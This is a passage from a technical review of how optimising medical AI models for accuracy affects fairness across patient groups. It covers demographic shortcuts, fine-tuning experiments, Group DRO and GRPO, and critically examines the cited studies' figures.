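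Outcomes are harder to predict for some groups, perhaps because their notes are shorter or their illnesses more complicated. As a model improves, each group's error approaches its own minimum, and the gap between groups approaches the difference between those minimums. If the gap was small at first only because the model performed poorly for every group (a floor effect), it will widen as the model improves.

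Chen and colleagues proved that at that point only new information can close the gap without making predictions worse for some group. Their intensive care model's error among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, though they could not say how much of that range was noise. They suggest collecting more data about these patients.

**Biased labels.** Optimising for accuracy is most misleading when the labels are wrong more often for one group. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have a heart condition, and doctors diagnosed it in 70 of the women and 90 of the men. A model that reproduces the records perfectly will score 100% for both groups while missing 30 women and 10 men. An earlier, less accurate version might have flagged some of those 30 women because their symptoms resembled those of women with a diagnosis. Each would have counted as a false alarm in testing, and further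 tuning would have trained the model not to flag them. This closes the measured accuracy gap between women and men but may widen the real gap in missed diagnoses.

**The same finding can mean different things in different groups, and some models cannot fit both.** For example, a blood test result above 50 might indicate disease in the larger group, while a result above 30 does so in the smaller one. A model that can apply only one cut-off will get the best average accuracy with one near 50, and it will miss disease in the smaller group's patients who score between 30 and 50. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is a difference in bias. Tuning the model further for average accuracy will move it closer to the larger group's cut-off and widen the gap. Replacing it with a model that can apply both cut-offs should narrow the gap, if the data contain enough cases from the smaller group to learn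 its cut-off.

Large language models are flexible enough to learn many such exceptions, so limited capacity is probably a bigger problem for small models. Limited flexibility may matter more when a developer chooses one of ten prompts to use for everyone, because the prompt that works best on average may not work best for each group.

### Demographic shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that helps a model predict the recorded answer but has no clinical basis. Demographic shortcuts use the patient's sex, race or age. They can raise accuracy, so optimising for accuracy may encourage them.

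Suppose that 100 women and 100 men have the same ambiguous symptoms, and that 60 of the women and 40 of the men have the disease. A model that ignores sex can be at most 50% accurate on these patients. A model that answers "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man is 60% accurate in both groups, but it finds every sick woman and misses every sick man. This happens because the model must answer yes or no, even though the women's risk is only moderately higher than the men's.

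Language models exaggerate demographic differences in a similar way. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 97% of the typical rheumatoid arthritis patients GPT-4 described were women, compared with about 66% of real patients. Always guessing "woman" for a real patient's sex would be right about 66% of the time, but guessing women and men in their true proportions would be right only about 55% of the time. Training a model to guess accurately could therefore encourage exaggeration, although nobody has established that this caused GPT-4's.

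Ahsan and colleagues looked for the source of such exaggeration inside a smaller open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct. In its descriptions of patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98% were female, whereas the true figure in the United States is about 64%. The researchers used activation patching, which copies some of the numbers a model computes while reading one text into its processing of another:

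1. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and saved its activations (the internal numbers) at the word "Male".
2. They asked for a description of a patient with sarcoidosis and, in one middle layer, replaced the activations at the end of the disease's name with the saved ones.
3. They multiplied the saved activations by two or more, because the unamplified copy had little effect.

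Every description then had a male patient, and the rest of the text stayed coherent. Activations from the words "prostate cancer" worked equally well, so the model had linked the disease to a general representation of maleness. Race was harder to locate. It depended on both early and middle layers, and replacing activations in several neighbouring layers at once worked better than replacing them in one.

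The same method changed the model's clinical judgements. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed their sex, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with "female" activations than with "male" ones, and 8.3 points more often with "Black" than with "White". Both figures varied considerably between four wordings of the question. The summaries were otherwise identical, so the model must have used the demographic information. The differences are not necessarily errors, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women.

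This experiment tested only one model and did not compare it with a version tuned for accuracy. It shows that demographic information is available inside the model and can change its answers, but it does not show that tuning makes the model rely on that information more.

The evidence from medical imaging is older and larger. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital to detect signs of disease. They then tested how well a simple program could predict a patient's age, race or sex from each model's internal representation of the X-rays. Models whose representations contained more demographic information also had larger gaps between patient groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation for age was 0.82 (1 would be perfect) when the task was to recognise a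 healthy X-ray. The gap between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points on some tasks.

A correlation across models does not prove that the shortcuts caused the gaps. Yang and colleagues note that a model can encode a patient's age without using it. However, methods that removed demographic information closed gaps on X-rays from the same hospital, which makes a causal role more plausible. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* also reports gaps in a newer model trained on both X-rays and text. The model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, and its gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

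Whether optimising for accuracy strengthens shortcuts should depend on the test data. If the test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, the shortcut still works and the developer has no reason to remove it. If they come from many hospitals where the pattern behind the shortcut differs, relying on the shortcut lowers accuracy, so optimising on those patients should weaken it. Developers should also be careful about removing all demographic information, because sex and age are sometimes real causes of disease.

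### Whether accuracy and fairness must conflict

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, set out a simple argument that fairness always reduces accuracy, then question what it implies. A fairness requirement rules out some of the models a developer could otherwise choose, and the best model in the smaller set cannot be more accurate than the best in the full set.

The argument is valid when the developer finds the best model in each set and measures accuracy on the same data in the same way. It does not establish how large the loss of accuracy is, and the loss can be zero. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) criticise researchers in the field for presuming that fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed. The main replies to the argument concern the labels, the information about each group, and the number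 of equally good models.

#### The labels may be wrong

If the labels are biased against a group, a fairer model may look less accurate only because its predictions differ from labels that are wrong. Wick and colleagues tested this in a simulation, since nobody has the true labels for a real biased dataset. They treated the recorded outcomes in the COMPAS data on reoffending as the truth, then made a second set of labels by adding errors that depended on the group. They trained models on the biased labels, some with a fairness requirement and some without. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary ones when scored against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when scored against the original labels.

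This result depends on the outcome being equally common in both groups, which is often not the case in medicine. Wick and colleagues required demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions), and in the main version of the test they also made the true rates equal. When they left the real difference in place, the requirement lowered accuracy at first and helped only once the labels were heavily biased. The more general lesson, that lower accuracy against doctors' past diagnoses does not always leave patients worse off, still applies to medicine.

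#### One group's data may contain less information

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the labels are correct and locate the problem in the other data. In their numerical example, people have a test score that varies around an average with a standard deviation of 1. Put in medical terms, healthy patients in group A average 0 and sick ones 4, while in group B healthy patients average 1 and sick ones 4. The scores of sick and healthy patients overlap more in group B. If half of each group is sick, the most accurate cut-off is halfway between the two averages, and the normal curve gives these error rates:

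| Choice of cut-off | Group A: sick patients missed | Group B: sick patients missed | Group A: total error | Group B: total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate for each group | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Equal misses, by changing group B's cut-off | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| Equal misses, by changing group A's cut-off | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.7% | 6.7% |

With only this score, equalising the share of missed cases either causes many more false alarms in group B or makes the model miss more sick patients in group A (levelling down).

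Dutta and colleagues then add a second measurement for group B, on which healthy patients average 1 and sick patients 2. The lowest possible error in group B falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. Reducing group B's missed cases to 2.3% now gives a total error of 7.3% instead of 9.1%. They prove that an extra measurement helps in this way only if it provides information about the disease that the existing data do not.

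They also proved that one can always construct ideal data on which the fair model is the most accurate. That theorem is less useful to a hospital, because real patients may not resemble such data. Like Chen and colleagues' work, theirs implies that when a group's records are less informative, better records can improve both accuracy and fairness, while a fairness requirement alone can only redistribute errors.

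#### Many models may be equally accurate

Model multiplicity occurs when several models are equally accurate on a task but differ in how they work or in their individual predictions. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that it often lets developers improve fairness without reducing accuracy. It also makes choosing on accuracy alone risky, because the model a developer happens to pick from several equally accurate ones can be an "arbitrarily bad pick" on fairness.

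A high average limits how poorly the chosen model can serve the smaller group, but only loosely. With the same 90/10 population, a model with 97% overall accuracy could be right for 97% of each group, or for everyone in the larger group and only 70% of the smaller one. A model with 90% overall accuracy could in theory be wrong about every patient in the smaller group.

Multiplicity can increase even as models become more accurate. Black and colleagues proved that models must come to agree as they approach the best possible predictor, but most models are far from that point, and a more complex model can be more sensitive to arbitrary choices in training, such as its random starting values. Two models that both score 97% on MedQA can disagree on at most 6% of its questions, but they may disagree much more about patients who differ from those in the exam.

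When Yang and colleagues trained X-ray models in the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Training on the same data with different objectives nearly removed that difference and kept overall performance similar.

But a fairer model may be hard to find. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, studied decisions in which patients compete for a limited number of places, for example in a care programme. There are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 patients from 25 who all qualify, and each choice is equally good by the usual measure. In a case study of healthcare allocation, the researchers collected many equally good models and found that the models' choices left out many of the less discriminatory options. They give three reasons:

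- Developers can train only a small sample of the possible models.
- They usually give places to the patients with the best scores, with no element of chance.
- Biases in the data can lead every good model to rate the same qualified patients poorly.

Training a model five times and keeping the fairest version may therefore achieve little if all five learned from the same flawed records.

Given these replies, the original argument applies only to developers who already have the most accurate model possible and trust their labels. Few developers of medical language models are in that position. For most, a fairer model of equal accuracy may well exist, but choosing on aggregate accuracy gives them no reason to look for it.

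### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of available systems for which neither accuracy nor fairness can improve without the other getting worse. Suppose the developer from the first example finds two more systems, D and E.

| System | Larger group (90%) | Smaller group (10%) | Gap | Aggregate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 79.0% |
| B | 84% | 64% | 20 points | 82.0% |
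| C | 83% | 75% | 8 points | 82.2% |
| D | 82% | 78% | 4 points | 81.6% |
| E | 74% | 74% | 0 points | 74.0% |

Systems A and B are not on the frontier, because C has a higher average and a smaller gap than either. Choosing between C and D involves a trade-off, because the system that is three points more accurate for the smaller group is 0.6 points less accurate overall.

System E is also on the frontier because no other system has a gap of zero, yet both groups do worse with E than with D. This happens because the gap is the frontier's measure of fairness, and levelling down reduces the gap. If the developer measures fairness by worst-group accuracy instead, only C and D remain on the frontier.

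Yang and colleagues drew such frontiers for their X-ray models and found that a small loss in overall performance could greatly reduce the gap. When they tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals, the models with the best balance in Boston often no longer had the best balance. Overall performance in Boston predicted overall performance elsewhere, but in five of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Models that encoded the least demographic information kept their fairness better than those chosen for the smallest gap. A frontier based on one hospital's patients, or one benchmark's questions, may therefore not hold for another's.

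### Objectives other than the average

Developers can build a preference for the smaller group into training itself. If *L* is a group's average loss and *w* its share of the examples, the main choices are:

- average loss: minimise *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … over all groups
- worst-group loss: minimise the largest of *L*₁, *L*₂, …
- average loss under a fairness constraint: minimise the average loss, but only among models whose gap is below a chosen limit

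A developer maximising average accuracy would choose system C from the table, while one using the worst-group objective would choose D. With the constrained objective, the developer would choose D if a gap of up to five points is allowed, but E if no gap is allowed. To avoid choosing E, the constrained objective needs a sensible limit on the gap or a minimum standard for each group. The worst-group objective always ranks D above E.

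The standard way to minimise worst-group loss is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), developed by Sagawa and colleagues. It gives each group a weight. After each batch of training examples, the program multiplies each group's weight by e^(*ηL*), where *L* is the group's loss and *η* sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, with *η* = 1, their new weights are 0.38 and 0.62. The group with the higher loss now has more influence, regardless of its size. When its loss falls below the other group's, the weights start to move back.

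Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which many medical datasets lack. It can also concentrate on the wrong group, because a high loss does not always mean that a group is poorly served. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used hospital records to predict which patients would die in hospital. About 0.7% of patients aged 18–29 died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75–89. A model that simply assigned each patient the death rate of their age group would have a loss of about 0.04 for the younger patients and 0.17 for the older ones. Group DRO would give more weight to the older patients, even though the model cannot distinguish between patients within either group.

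Pfohl and colleagues therefore tried a version that subtracted this baseline from each group's loss, and another that adjusted the weights according to how well the model ranked patients by risk within each group. In their experiments, which did not involve language models, neither these versions nor the original consistently beat ordinary average-loss training. If a group's loss is high because its outcomes are hard to predict, giving the group extra weight cannot lower its loss much and may make the model worse for other groups.

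## Fine-tuning on medical data

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. A developer who fine-tunes on a hospital's records trains the model to reproduce what happened to patients there, or what their doctors decided. If the hospital treated some patient groups differently, the model can learn that difference.

### How a model can learn a hospital's habits

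Training repeats the same steps for thousands of cases:

1. The model reads a case, such as a patient's notes followed by "Should this patient receive an opioid?", and gives each possible answer a probability.
2. A program calculates the loss, which is −log(probability of the recorded answer). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave that answer a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it gave 90%.
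3. The program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

For a yes-or-no question, each case pushes the model towards "yes" or "no" with a strength of

- push = recorded answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) − predicted probability of yes

Suppose a hospital's records cover 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients with similar pain, and its doctors gave opioids to 60% of the White patients and 45% of the Black patients. If a model starts at 50% for everyone, each "yes" gives it a push of +0.5 and each "no" a push of −0.5. The average push is +0.10 for White patients and −0.05 for Black patients, and it reaches zero for each group only when the model's probabilities are 60% and 45%. If the model must then answer yes or no, it will recommend opioids for all the White patients and none of the Black patients. This matches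 the doctors' decisions in 57.5% of cases, compared with the 52.5% possible without using race.

Even if the notes don't mention race, a model can pick up the same pattern from an interpreter's presence, the name of a clinic or a doctor's choice of words.

Fine-tuning can also make a model depend less on a patient's identity. Before fine-tuning, a model may rely on stereotypes from its general training data, and thousands of real cases can teach it to use vital signs and diagnoses instead. If the fine-tuning data repeat each case with several patient identities and the same answer, the training updates linked to identity cancel out.

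Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers, while a typical correction (of "rank 8") has only 65,536. That is probably still enough to link a word such as "Black" to an answer, so LoRA is unlikely to prevent the problem by itself.

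None of the experiments below separates the effect of optimising for accuracy from the effect of training on new data. Most also train and test models on MIMIC, a public collection of anonymised records from one Boston hospital, so demographic shortcuts learned in training would still work in the tests.

### Six tasks before and after

*Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng, 2024) tested one model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with prompts alone and after LoRA fine-tuning. Two of the tasks used MIMIC records. In a third, the model used text messages between patients and health coaches to predict whether the patient would meet the next exercise goal. In two more, it read a role-played conversation and judged whether the speaker had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or neither.

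The table gives the equal opportunity difference before and after fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues treated the good outcome as the positive one, so a value of −9.4 means the model correctly classified low-risk Black patients 9.4 percentage points less often than low-risk White patients.

| Task (test cases) | Accuracy | Black minus White | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year (500) | 73.0% → 68.1% | −4.2 → −9.4 | −5.9 → −5.3 |
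| Readmission within 90 days (500) | 53.3% → 48.2% | −0.5 → +4.9 | −2.3 → +1.1 |
| Meeting an exercise goal (60) | 70.0% → 70.0% | −6.7 → +18.3 (Black minus Hispanic) | −6.2 → −19.2 |
| Diagnosis, chat with a neighbour (261) | 33.0% → 49.4% | 0 → −4.5 | 0 → +6.5 |
| Diagnosis, complaint to a landlord (261) | 34.1% → 41.4% | 0 → +2.5 | 0 → −4.7 |

Fine-tuning widened the racial gap in all five tasks, but this is weak evidence about the effect of greater accuracy, because accuracy rose only in the two diagnosis tasks. In those tasks the prompted model had called every speaker schizophrenic, so its gaps were zero and could only grow. In the two hospital tasks, fine-tuning lowered accuracy and widened the gap.

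The changes may also be partly due to chance. When 500 patients are divided by outcome and race, a five-point change is within ordinary sampling error, and the exercise task had only 60 test cases. The cause of any real change is also unclear, because Zhou and colleagues sampled the data so that outcomes were about equally common in each group, which should have left the model little to learn from race alone.

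Their sixth task is more relevant to the question, because accuracy rose from a reasonable starting point. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 MedQA questions and tested it on 175 others about patients from particular ethnic groups. Judging by the published percentages, 25 of these were about Hispanic patients and 50 were about each of the other groups.

| Questions about | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
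|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 60% | 86% |
| White patients | 66% | 76% |
| Asian patients | 56% | 62% |
| Hispanic patients | 52% | 52% |
| All 175 | 59.4% | 71.4% |

After fine-tuning, the gap between the best and worst served groups grew from 14 to 34 points, although no group did worse than before. Accuracy rose most for Black patients and ended higher than for White patients, so the majority group did not benefit most. The result for Hispanic patients is based on only 25 questions, of which the model answered 13 correctly both before and after fine-tuning. Some groups' questions may also be harder than others' or more similar to the training questions.

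### Greater accuracy and sensitivity to identity

In *mFARM*, Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, a counterfactual test of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after LoRA fine-tuning. The models did two yes-or-no tasks built from MIMIC: whether an emergency patient needed immediate treatment (6,800 cases) and whether an inpatient should receive opioid painkillers (1,812 cases). Each case had 13 versions. One mentioned neither race nor sex, and the other twelve combined four races with "male", "female" or "intersex".

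Their fairness score combines five measures of how much the model's probability of answering "yes" depends on the description of the patient. A score of 1 means they detected no dependence.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | BioLlama | 49.2% → 73.8% | 0.847 → 0.883 |
| Triage | Qwen | 63.2% → 74.2% | 0.690 → 0.628 |
| Triage | Mistral | 51.3% → 73.2% | 0.916 → 0.675 |
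| Triage | BioMistral | 51.2% → 73.7% | 0.474 → 0.720 |
| Opioids | BioLlama | 51.2% → 85.4% | 0.674 → 0.672 |
| Opioids | Qwen | 73.4% → 87.1% | 0.669 → 0.772 |
| Opioids | Mistral | 50.0% → 85.2% | 0.706 → 0.899 |
| Opioids | BioMistral | 74.2% → 86.6% | 0.795 → 0.670 |

Accuracy rose in all eight cases. Fairness rose in four, fell in three and barely changed in one, and its average went from 0.72 to 0.74. Adappanavar and colleagues conclude that accuracy and fairness reinforce each other, but these figures fit better with fine-tuning having no consistent effect on fairness. (One of their tables gives Mistral's first triage score as 0.716. Their other tables have 0.916, which also matches the score they calculated by combining it with accuracy.)

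Half the correct answers were "yes", so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. Five of the eight scores before fine-tuning were close to that, and the researchers found that the untuned models often defaulted to one answer. Fine-tuning largely stopped this, which benefits every patient group. The defaulting also makes the fairness scores from before fine-tuning hard to interpret. Mistral had the highest fairness score in triage when its answers were little better than guesses, and lost much of that fairness once fine-tuning made it useful. In the three cases where the untuned model was clearly better than chance, fairness fell in two and rose in one after fine-tuning.

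The combined score also hides that one of its five components, mean difference, got worse in five of the eight cases. Mean difference measures whether some groups consistently get higher or lower probabilities than others, so it is the component closest to an allocation disparity. Two other components were perfect in almost every case, before and after, which kept the combined scores up.

The mean difference component counts how often a description raises or lowers the probability of "yes", not by how much, so even this component does not show how many patients would be treated differently. A model that gave Black patients a probability 0.1 points lower in every case would score worse than one that gave them a much lower probability in a few cases.

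The fairness scores are also unstable. Just storing the untuned models' weights at lower precision, a memory-saving change unrelated to patients, moved BioLlama's opioid score from 0.674 to 0.956 and BioMistral's triage score from 0.474 to 0.767. No change after fine-tuning was larger, so any single row of the table is weak evidence.

The design may also have favoured a good result. The researchers balanced the number of patients in each group and kept all 13 versions of a case together when they split the data. If they trained on all the versions, the model saw each training case with every identity and the same correct answer, which would teach it to ignore identity. A hospital fine-tuning on its ordinary records would not get this benefit. The researchers also did not report accuracy for each group of real patients.

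### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

The widest reported difference in fairness between fine-tuned and prompted models comes from Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*. The models had to decide whether a sentence in a patient's record portrayed the patient negatively, for example by calling someone "noncompliant" without considering why. The researchers fine-tuned five small models from the BERT family, which classify text instead of writing it, on 3,543 labelled sentences. They compared these with five larger models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, prompted with zero to 32 labelled examples.

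The table shows the average gap across the five models of each kind. The prompted models were tested with four different numbers of examples, and the table gives the highest of the four averages. For age and race, the gap is the difference between the most extreme group and the median group.

| | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate gap by sex | 3.7 points | 0.7 |
| True positive rate gap by age | 7.7 points | 1.0 |
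| True positive rate gap by race | 4.6 points | 1.3 |
| False positive rate gap by sex | 2.6 points | 0.8 |
| False positive rate gap by age | 2.7 points | 1.6 |
| False positive rate gap by race | 3.1 points | 1.3 |
| Accuracy of the best model | 94.5% | 87.7% |

The fine-tuned models were more accurate and had wider gaps between patient groups, as one would expect if accuracy came at the expense of fairness. A floor effect is unlikely to explain this, since the best prompted model was right nearly nine times in ten. But the researchers fine-tuned different, smaller models, not Llama 3 or Gemma 2, so the wider gaps could come from those models' design or size, or from the training.

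RoBERTa, the best fine-tuned model, was more accurate overall than Llama 3 with 32 examples because it raised fewer false alarms. About 86% of Llama 3's flags were correct, compared with 95% of RoBERTa's. But Llama 3 found about 94% of the stigmatising sentences, while RoBERTa found 91%. Anyone mainly concerned about stigma that goes unnoticed would prefer Llama 3, which found more of it on average and had smaller gaps between patient groups.

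Chen, Alfred and Cohen suggest that fine-tuning concentrates on well-represented groups. About 64% of the sentences concerned White patients. The labels also differed between groups in a way that a model could learn, with 72% of sentences about patients aged 26–50 labelled stigmatising, against 55% for those over 75. The researchers did not test either explanation, for instance by training on a balanced sample.

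The racial gaps may be due to chance. The whole dataset has only 69 stigmatising sentences about Asian patients. If a model were truly 90% sensitive for every race, its measured sensitivity for Asian patients would typically be off by three or four points, even in a test that used all 69. The prompted models' average racial gaps of about one point are smaller than chance alone would usually produce, and the fine-tuned models' 4.6 points are about what chance would produce. The age gap, which reached 10.8 points for RoBERTa, is more convincing because the age groups are larger.

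### Prompted models and locally trained ones

Hospitals can also train a conventional prediction model on their own records instead of using a language model. In the comparison by Brown and colleagues, GPT-4 probably showed only small gaps between patient groups because its predictions were close to guesswork. Their main fairness measure averages the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. A model that flags patients at random flags the same share of sick and healthy patients in every group, so both differences are zero apart from sampling error. Adding five similar past cases to the prompt barely helped, raising GPT-4's scores for predicting discharge and intensive care by less than 0.01 each on a scale from 0.5 (guesswork) to 1 (perfect).

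Newer language models predict much better. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, compared 15 GPT-style models, five BERT-style models and 11 conventional ones, mostly on using hospital records to predict whether a patient would die in hospital or be readmitted. With only the notes from a patient's first 24 hours, DeepSeek-R1 without fine-tuning scored 0.908 on the same scale for predicting death. The best fine-tuned BERT-style model, GatorTron, scored 0.880.

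Zhu and colleagues checked fairness by age, sex and race. They found that fine-tuning often raised accuracy but occasionally created or worsened disparities, and they suspect that the models had learned accidental links between demographics and outcomes. The best of the prompted models were generally fairer than many of the conventional models. Better prompts, including some with worked examples, often improved both accuracy and fairness.

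This study is the most recent evidence that fine-tuning can widen gaps between patient groups. For the smaller language models, the researchers compared results before and after fine-tuning, first training only a simple classifier on the unchanged model's output and then training the model as well. But the main article gives no numbers for the fairness results, so it doesn't show how often the gaps widened or by how much.

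The groups were also very small. Each test set had 200 patients, and only 17 in the main MIMIC set died in hospital. If eight of the 17 were women, missing one more of them would lower the true positive rate for women by 12.5 percentage points. One would expect "occasionally" worse results from chance in a sample this small, but also from a real but uneven effect.

During fine-tuning, the language models also read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each note, whereas the prompted models could read 8,192. Cutting off the notes would lose the most information about patients with long histories, who are probably older on average. Some of the disparity that seems to come from fine-tuning could therefore come from this cutoff.

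Floor effects may still explain part of the prompted models' fairness advantage over conventional ones. The conventional models used tables of test results and vital signs, and language models remain weaker on such data. GPT-5 scored 0.813 when predicting death from these tables, while the best fully trained conventional model scored 0.943. On written notes, the leading prompted models were more accurate than the fine-tuned ones, so a floor effect cannot explain their better fairness there.

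Zhu and colleagues tested the largest models only with prompts, and none of these researchers fine-tuned a language model with more than about 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a much larger model could have a different effect. Such a model may already contain enough medical knowledge to need only small changes, or it may learn subtle demographic patterns more easily.

### Specialised medical models

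Many hospitals would choose a model already trained on medical text rather than fine-tune one themselves. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) compared three such models with ten general-purpose models in 15 languages. One test measured how often the models filled in a blank in a medical sentence with a gender-neutral word such as "they". The table shows the medical models and some of the general-purpose ones, with the languages grouped by how much training text exists. The first group includes English and Hindi, the second includes Russian and Bengali, and the third includes Swahili and Nepali.

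| Model | High-resource languages | Middle | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 32.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| UltraMedical (medical) | 28.5% | 23.0% | 18.8% |
| MMed-Llama (medical) | 33.8% | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.3% | 30.3% | 26.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.9% | 64.7% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama | 29.8% | 14.0% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5% | 83.7% | 52.8% |

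In a second test, the models were asked to choose between patients on non-medical grounds, such as whether to give the last ventilator to a rich patient or a poor one. The correct response was to refuse. In high-resource languages, the medical models refused about 36% of the time, compared with 45% for Llama 3.2 3B and 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers conclude that medical models are more biased than general ones, which is true on average, but some general models did worse. DeepSeek-R1-Llama chose neutral words less often than all three medical models outside the high-resource languages. In the high-resource languages, the small Qwen-2 1.5B refused to choose between patients slightly less often than the three medical models did.

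Size does not explain the medical models' low scores, since Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini are both small and outscored all three medical models on both tests. The starting model may matter more. At least two of the three medical models are versions of Llama, but the researchers did not test the Llama models they were built from. The closest relative tested was Llama 3.2 3B, which scored about four points higher than the best medical model on the first test. That gap is only weak evidence that medical training lowered the medical models' scores.

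Another possible cause is that fine-tuning makes models less cautious. General-purpose models usually get extra training to refuse harmful requests and avoid stereotypes, and later training on medical questions, which nearly always have an answer, could weaken those habits. The same benchmark offers some support for this. When told to decline if unsure, the medical models declined about 40% of the time in the middle group of languages, compared with 74% for Llama 3.2 3B. If fine-tuning does have this effect, an accuracy score would not detect it.

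Neither bias test measures whether a model is less accurate for any patient group. A model that writes "she" for a nurse may still diagnose women and men equally well. For language groups, *CLINIC* has a more relevant test, which adds an irrelevant risk factor to a case, rules it out, and checks whether the answer stays the same. On a scale where 1 means an identical answer, OpenBioLLM scored 0.724 in high-resource languages and 0.614 in low-resource ones. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.648 and 0.540, so the medical model was more consistent in both groups but had a similar gap between them.

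*mFARM* allows a closer comparison because BioMistral is a biomedical version of Mistral and is the same size. Before any further fine-tuning, both models were about 51% accurate at triage, but BioMistral's fairness score was 0.474 against Mistral's 0.916. For opioids, BioMistral was both more accurate (74.2% against 50.0%) and fairer (0.795 against 0.706). Medical training was therefore associated with much greater sensitivity to identity in triage and slightly less for opioids. However, Mistral's accuracy was near chance in both tasks, so its high fairness score in triage may be another floor effect.

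Specialised models carry these risks and may not be more accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for medical questions were not clearly better than general-purpose ones at predicting patient outcomes, and several could not follow the instructions well enough for the researchers to score them. A hospital should therefore not assume that a medical model will predict better on average, and it would still need to test the model on each of its own patient groups.

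## Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching correct answers by its own reasoning, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce recorded answers. This use of reinforcement learning saves the expense of having doctors grade the attempts. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes its use for diagnosis from medical images and for writing radiology reports. *InfiMed2* (2026) describes a medical model trained this way on image questions and 1,800 MedQA questions, with eight attempts at each question. Nine-tenths of the reward was for accuracy and the rest was for keeping to the required format, so the reward did not depend on who the patient was.

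### How GRPO updates a model

GRPO, the most common version, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at a question, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program turns each reward into a score relative to the other attempts: score = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
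4. Training makes the words in attempts with positive scores more probable and the words in attempts with negative scores less probable, in proportion to the score.

Suppose a question describes a woman with jaw pain and nausea, and the correct next step is an electrocardiogram. The model makes eight attempts and chooses it in two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 0.75 / 0.43 = +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. The table shows other possible outcomes.

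| Correct attempts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If every attempt at a question fails, or every attempt succeeds, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (Adding a tiny constant to the standard deviation avoids dividing by zero.)

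Rewarding a correct answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, because the update covers the whole attempt. If the model guesses lupus mainly because the patient is a young Black woman, and the guess is right, training makes the model more likely to use that shortcut again.

### Questions that give no signal

These zero scores could plausibly harm minority patients. If a model rarely diagnoses a group's cases correctly, all its attempts at a given case will often fail, and the group will contribute little to training. Supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem, since it pushes hardest on the cases the model gets most wrong.

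But GRPO ignores easy questions just as often as hard ones. With eight attempts, the chance of getting no signal depends on how often the model answers the question correctly:

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Chance of no signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

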